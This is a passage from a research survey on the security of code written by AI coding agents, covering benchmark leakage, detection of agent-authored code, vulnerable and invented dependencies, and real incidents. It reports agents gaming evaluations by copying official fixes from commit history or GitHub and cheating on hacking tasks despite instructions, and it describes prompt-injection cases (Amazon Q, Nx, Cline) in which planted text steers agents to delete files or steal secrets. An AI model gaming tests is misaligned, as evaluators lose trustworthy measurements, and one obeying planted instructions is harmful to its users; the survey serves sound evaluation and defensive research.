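Deleting the commits made after the bug removes the agent's most direct route to the fix. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in software that runs across several machines, flagged runs in which the agent searched the commit history for the bug's issue number. GPT-5.4 did this in 102 of 360 attempts (28.3%), but in only four (1.1%) after the researchers removed later commits. They also had to rename the task folders, whose names gave the agent the issue number to search for.

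Git, the usual system for recording changes, keeps a commit's contents for a while after the last label pointing to it is gone, so *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) also forces Git to discard the leftover data. An audit of 386 runs still found five in which the agent had opened an older commit that touched a file the fix would later change. Removing those commits would have changed the task, so the researchers excluded the runs.

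*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of general programming tasks, can also retain later commits. It proposes comparing the same agent's pass rates with and without those commits, which would measure how much the leak matters as well as how often an agent uses it.

A stricter approach gives the agent the project as a single commit, as Le and colleagues do by default. This also removes information the agent could legitimately use, such as the reason for an odd piece of code, so the benchmark no longer resembles a developer's normal working conditions. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocks the two usual commands for reading the history. Where the harness cannot block them, it marks a successful run as failed if either appears in the log, so a run would fail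 even if the agent used the command only to see how the project words its commit messages.

Copies of a fix outside the version history need a separate search. Wu and colleagues removed the project's compiled files, its installed Python modules and the package managers' cached downloads. They then rebuilt the container image as a single layer, because a file deleted in a later layer can still be recovered from an earlier one. *AuraForge* (2026), which prepares security tasks for training agents, reruns the tests after each removal. If the tests need a file that reveals the fix, the researchers drop the task.

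### Cutting off the network

After Endor Labs hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed file from GitHub. For Vyper, a programming language for blockchain programs, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code submitted a patch identical to the official one. It did this kind of thing in only four of 200 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, did so in up to 28.5%. The container itself has to be offline because, as Le and colleagues point out, an agent that can run shell commands can still download files when its web-search tool is turned off.

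Working offline can make an agent look less capable. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the build tool could not reach its online package store. Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 found the packages already on the machine and compiled their code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blamed the failure on the network and submitted a file that called a nonexistent function. The model made that mistake itself, but with a working connection the build would probably have exposed it.

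Asking agents not to look up answers is a weaker safeguard. Endor Labs found that copying became rare when it gave agents a long list of forbidden actions and warned them that it would check. Instructions worked less completely in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The strictest wording cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the instruction increased cheating. Some agents switched from searching the web to probing the test system. Because these were hacking tasks, the percentages may not apply to coding tasks.

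Evaluators still have to read the logs even when they take precautions. CAISI built a language-model tool to do this and found leaked solutions in its own past agent tests, and people confirmed each case.

### Code the model has not seen

Researchers can reduce the effect of memorisation by changing the code, as Lian and colleagues did for most tasks in the first A.S.E benchmark. The model can then no longer rely on word-for-word recall, but it may still recognise the project and the general form of the fix.

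Security experts wrote 35 new Java applications for the Last Secure Code Benchmark, so their exact code is unlikely to be in training data. In a rough comparison of the published results, the joint rate across all six models was 17.8% on the new applications and 22.3% on the 115 public vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 had a higher rate on the new code (about 34% against 22%), while GPT-5.6-Sol had a lower one (about 16% against 27%). The overall gap could reflect memory, but the new applications are all in Java and have a different mix of weaknesses, so it is weak evidence either way.

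Another option is to use only vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training ended. This rules out memory of the official fix, but the model may still remember the vulnerable code, which was usually public long before the disclosure. A benchmark of recent CVEs could therefore make models look worse than they are. Such a benchmark also becomes outdated with each new model, and models with different training dates may need different tasks.

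Some researchers test what a model remembers by withholding the project. *DistDebug-Bench* gave GPT-5.4 the bug reports for 66 faults without code, tools, history or internet access, and the model could not explain the causes in as much detail as it could with the repository. This is good evidence that reading the code contributed to its results, but it does not rule out recall, since the surrounding code may prompt a memory that a bug report alone does not.

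### Signs that a run is a test

An agent may also behave differently if something in its workspace suggests that it is being evaluated. Day and colleagues, who planted instructions in README files, tested this by adding a prefix to the project folder's name that identified the project as a prompt-injection test. The agent, gpt-oss-120b in OpenCode, saw the name in every file path. The attack success rate was 25.7% with the ordinary name and 3.0 points lower with the prefix, a difference that chance could explain.

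The model mentioned prompt injection in its reasoning in 2.2% of these sessions. Each time, it treated the name as a description of the project's purpose, not as a warning.

Even with 1,000 sessions per condition, the true drop could be almost seven points, or somewhat more because all the sessions came from ten projects. The test covered one open model, which is now well behind the frontier. Day and colleagues suggest that newer models might react to such names, and recommend neutral ones. They noticed that the agent did things in a different order when Git listed the planted files as new, but they did not measure the effect on the attack success rate.

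## Agent-written and agent-related vulnerabilities in real projects

Benchmark builders work hard to hide the fix from the agent and to keep its workspace from looking like a test. Real projects avoid both problems, because agents have been sending changes to public repositories since at least late 2024, and the people who accept those changes want working software. But these changes come without an exploit or a hidden security test, and often without a reliable sign of who wrote them.

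### Working out which code came from an agent

Most studies identify agent-written code by the traces agents leave. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that these were identified by the agents' own GitHub accounts, labels added by the agents' platforms, and commit metadata. Claude Code adds a line to its commits that names Claude as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million commits with this line over 13 months.

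A user can delete that line, or paste an agent's code into their own commit. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories whose developers had logged sessions with AI tools, and 57.1% of them had no commits credited to AI. Some of those sessions may have produced no code, so this figure does not measure how much agent work is hidden, but the lack of an AI credit is still weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

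Traces can also mislead in the other direction. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched for signs of agents in the commits cited by GitHub's security advisories. They had to drop 29 of the 498 advisories they found because the match came from a person's name. (Claude and Devin are both first names.)

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a detector that classifies code as AI-written based on the code itself rather than signatures. The researchers applied it to commits from 1,000 leading repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Some weakness classes were over-represented in the code labelled as AI-written, and nearly identical insecure templates appeared in unrelated projects. This could be because many developers use the same models, but a detector that mislabels common boilerplate as AI-written would produce much the same pattern.

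### Agents and people in the same repositories

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from humans, all from AIDev and dated December 2024 to July 2025. The human pull requests come only from repositories that also received agents' pull requests. Kraishan searched the added lines of the 8,933 pull requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code for text that matches eight weakness classes, such as hard-coded passwords. The search found at least one match in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

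A pattern match does not confirm a vulnerability. An early version of the path-traversal pattern also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern. The search also could not find missing permission checks, a common flaw in code that agents write in benchmarks.

The 2.9% is a pooled rate, and the rates for individual products also differed widely, at 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were much longer (a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people), which gives a match more places to occur, and only 241 were analysed. Per line, the differences between people and each agent were negligible. Codex supplied about 59% of the agents' analysed pull requests, so the pooled rate mostly describes Codex in its first months. People may also have given agents smaller,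 better-specified tasks.

A later study suggests the opposite. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects with sustained agent use from May 2025 to May 2026 and identified agents by commit signatures. They ran the analyser Semgrep and a vulnerable-package scanner on the changed files before and after each commit. Per changed line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep security warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings. Per changed line in dependency files, agents introduced 1.10 times as many known package vulnerabilities.

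The two studies differ in period, tools and unit of measurement. Kraishan mainly compares pull requests by whether they have any match, while Xia and Miller count warnings per line. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the matches or warnings. In Xia and Miller's data, later bug fixes changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of those written by people. For fixes labelled as security fixes, the difference could have been due to chance.

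Agent code miscounted as human would make the true gap larger than the measured one, because it raises the measured rate for human code. For example, if a third of the lines that Xia and Miller counted as human came from agents and were as flawed as other agent code, the measured ratio of 1.51 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.0. The one-third share is hypothetical, but Xia and Miller also expect the bias to run in this direction.

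Most individual changes affect security very little. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which attracted no discussion, left the project's number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged. This is a net figure, so a pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another would count as unchanged.

### CVEs traced to agents' commits

A published CVE is stronger evidence than a warning because someone has reported a specific flaw and usually described its effect. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* publicly tracks CVEs and similar advisories for vulnerable code written by AI tools. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical.

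Like SecureVibeBench, Vibe Security Radar starts from the fix and traces the changed lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that commit for signatures of 40 AI tools. Finally, a language model reads the fix and judges whether the commit with the signature caused the flaw. The line history can point to the wrong commit, such as one that only reformatted the code. According to Vibe Security Radar, the model check reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

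Five of the ten newest entries on 24 March were in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one of them, CVE-2026-22171, OpenClaw put a name supplied from outside into a file path without checking it, the same weakness as in the archive importer. In another, CVE-2026-32021, it checked senders against an approved list by display name, which senders can change.

The 78 cases are 0.17% of the advisories scanned, but this is not the AI tools' share of vulnerabilities. The tracker could follow a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and 78 is about 0.7% of those. Hanqing Zhao, one of the tracker's researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the confirmed count was a lower bound and that the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but most traces were gone, so the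 team could confirm only about 20. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* estimates the true number of cases at 400 to 700, which is a guess about how many the method misses.

The same article reports six new AI-linked CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Part of the rise may come from more searching for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures showing that total CVE disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That growth, about double in seven months, is too slow to explain a rise of about sixfold in two months, though a burst of reports about one or two projects might explain it.

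The 78 CVEs also can't be turned into a meaningful rate. Dividing them by the 7.8 million commits signed by Claude gives about one per 100,000 commits, but most of those commits belong to projects that no security researcher has examined, and many may have changed only text or settings. GitHub estimates that flaws typically take years to surface, and the oldest of these commits were only about a year old at the time of the tracker's count. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that people build throwaway applications with AI tools, and flaws in those never reach a public register.

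Agents also fix vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found signs of agents in commits linked to 469 advisories, and for 448 of these, a commit credited an agent directly. Most of these commits are presumably fixes, so counting agents' signatures without tracing each flaw to its origin would blame agents for flaws they repaired. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which GitHub Copilot added a command-injection risk to the network tool hysteria2 and later helped remove it.

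### Vulnerable, outdated and invented packages

Agents can also introduce vulnerabilities through the dependencies they choose. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 package changes across 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests in AIDev. For each added or updated package, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened.

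| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Package changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

A new major version often breaks existing code, so the agents' choices were harder to repair. Agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerable versions than they fixed, while people's changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The human figure may partly reflect bulk upgrades, since people made almost ten package changes per pull request and agents made fewer than two. Singla and colleagues treat the human numbers as context because they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks.

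Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests written by agents added a new dependency. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 dependency additions by agents, so either a few pull requests added very many packages or the two teams counted differently. If a few pull requests account for most of the additions, the 2.46% figure is less certain than a sample of 37,574 suggests.

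Newer agents still choose old package versions in laboratory tests. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave each agent 60 small tasks that required a package but did not name one, and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code chose a version other than the latest in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The study did not compare the agents with human developers.

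An outdated version is not always vulnerable. All 30 runs per agent that involved GitHub Actions (GitHub's automation service) used outdated versions, and without those runs the rates of outdated choices fall to about 10% and 22%. The agents almost always got the latest version when they used an installation command that looks it up, and most of their outdated choices came from typing a version number from memory. Sharma and colleagues built a hook, a small program that checks each choice before the harness writes it to disk. It moved the agents to the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs. But the newest release can be dangerous if an attacker has just taken over the package, so some teams wait a few days before updating.

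Models also name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models and checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the model named them, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Of the nonexistent names, 104 appeared in answers from all five models.

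Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The other registrations were not necessarily attacks, since researchers and registries also reserve names. The models answered without tools. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one, so it may end up with fewer invented names. But if an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error.

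### Why a vulnerable package may be harmless

The 2.46% reported by Singla and colleagues is a percentage of versions. Whether an attacker can use a flaw depends on reachability, meaning whether the application can run the flawed code on input the attacker controls.

One of the Georgia Tech cases shows the difference. PDFME, a package for PDF documents, had a flaw that let a specially made file exhaust the computer's memory. Three applications might all contain the vulnerable version:

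- The first lets visitors upload PDF files and reads them with PDFME. A visitor can crash it.
- The second uses PDFME to read only the company's own invoice template. The flawed code runs, but an attacker would first need to replace the template.
- The third uses another part of PDFME and never reads a PDF file, so the flawed code never runs.

A scanner that compares version numbers flags all three applications. Reachability tools follow function calls from the points where outside input enters to see whether any path leads to the flawed function, which rules out the third application. Separating the first from the second also requires knowing who controls the input. The tools can miss a path when a program chooses which function to call at run time, so finding no path does not prove that none exists.

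Reachability can also change. If an agent later adds an upload page to the second application, the old flaw becomes exploitable even though nobody has changed the package. A team that leaves a vulnerable version in place because nothing reaches it needs to check again after such changes.

Singla and colleagues did not test reachability, so their figures cannot show whether agents create more exploitable applications than people do. Reachability matters less for malicious packages, because many run their code during installation, before the application calls anything.

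### What severity scores and lists of exploited flaws add

Severity is usually scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how difficult the attack is (for example, whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account) with the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score describes the flaw in general, so the PDFME flaw has the same base score in all three applications.

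Singla and colleagues found that agents and people chose package versions with nearly the same rate of critical vulnerabilities. They counted 290 in the versions agents chose and 305 in those people chose, or 0.77 and 0.76 per 100 packages. Agents did worse at lower severity ratings, introducing 1.67 high-severity vulnerabilities per 100 packages, compared with 0.71 for people.

Vulnerabilities that don't exist can still receive high severity scores. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

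Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, such as those of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck, record flaws that attackers have used. Google's researchers saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year was about 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. The rates differ nearly sixfold because each organisation counts the attacks that its own sources reveal. A flaw missing from a list may therefore have been exploited without anyone reporting it.

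VulnCheck found that 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI tools helped to discover (1.3%) had been exploited. People wrote much of the affected software, so this rate doesn't show how often flaws in agent-written code are exploited. The Georgia Tech tracker's public list gives each case a severity but does not record whether anyone has exploited it.

### Attacks that reached agents' users

Coding agents have been attacked in practice, though the damage is often hard to measure. In July 2025, an outsider got a change accepted into the public repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. A released version then contained an instruction for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the planted code failed because of a syntax error and changed nothing in customers' systems. The case still shows that such an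 instruction can pass through a large company's release process and reach users.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The package stole passwords and access keys during installation. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's agent on the machine, it also prompted the agent to search for files worth stealing. The attackers posted the stolen data in public repositories, which let outsiders measure the leak. The security company Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub access keys in the data. The package collected many keys without an agent's help, so this total does not show how much the agents contributed.

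The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in an issue could take control of this agent and expose the key for publishing new versions of Cline. Soon afterwards, someone published an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on users' machines, and Khan attributes the theft of the key to this flaw. The company StepSecurity estimated that the version was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is not malware, so the established harm is unwanted software with broad access to users' machines, but an attacker could have installed malware the same way.

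These cases do not show how often attacks succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Rewriting the Software Supply Chain, but is it Secure?* cites Google research from September 2026 that describes AI coding tools as a primary target and a contributor to several large compromises of software packages. It is unclear how many victims were harmed because an agent followed planted instructions and how many because a malicious package ran on its own. Such accounts also miss successful attacks that left no public trace. Attackers can also exploit the agents' own software. For example, a critical flaw in the OpenCode harness let a hostile server run code on a developer's machine.

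### Do the field results agree with the benchmarks?

Reported rates of insecure code vary widely. In an October 2026 test by the security company Veracode, 38% of tasks ended in insecure code (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*). In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, about 72% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions were vulnerable. In public repositories, 2.9% of agents' pull requests matched an insecure pattern.

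These numbers can all be right, because benchmark tasks come from places where developers made mistakes, and probably few pull requests touch such places. For example, if 4% of pull requests did and agents failed on 72% of those, 2.9% of all pull requests would end up vulnerable. The true share is unknown, and Kraishan's matches are not vulnerabilities, so the agreement with Kraishan's figure is a coincidence. The example still shows that a low rate in everyday work is not evidence that agents handle the difficult places well.

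The types of flaw in Georgia Tech's list are roughly consistent with the benchmark results. In the benchmark, agents did badly at permission checks and request forgery and best at memory safety. Of the ten newest cases in the list, three bypassed a permission rule, two involved files outside the permitted location and one was request forgery. The list had only one case in C or C++. This is only weak evidence, because half of the ten cases come from a single project, and memory errors are rare in TypeScript and JavaScript, which most of the affected projects use.

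Benchmarks also differ from real projects in that they test whatever the agent submits, while a project can review a change and reject or correct it before merging. Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more pull requests without review reworked agents' code more, relative to people's code. An increase of ten percentage points in unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more rework. This is only indirect evidence that reviewers keep agents' vulnerabilities out, because it covers all kinds of rework and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

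Current evidence doesn't settle whether agents write less secure code than people, because the benchmarks lack a fair human baseline and the field studies, which have one, use weak methods for detecting vulnerabilities. In later results, agents do somewhat worse than people, with more warnings per line, but in Kraishan's earlier sample they do as well or slightly better. A better test would draw a random sample of merged changes by agents and by people, matched by task and project, and have security experts try to exploit each one. The sample would have to be large, because if a few percent of changes are vulnerable, a thousand from each group would yield only a few dozen vulnerabilities per group.
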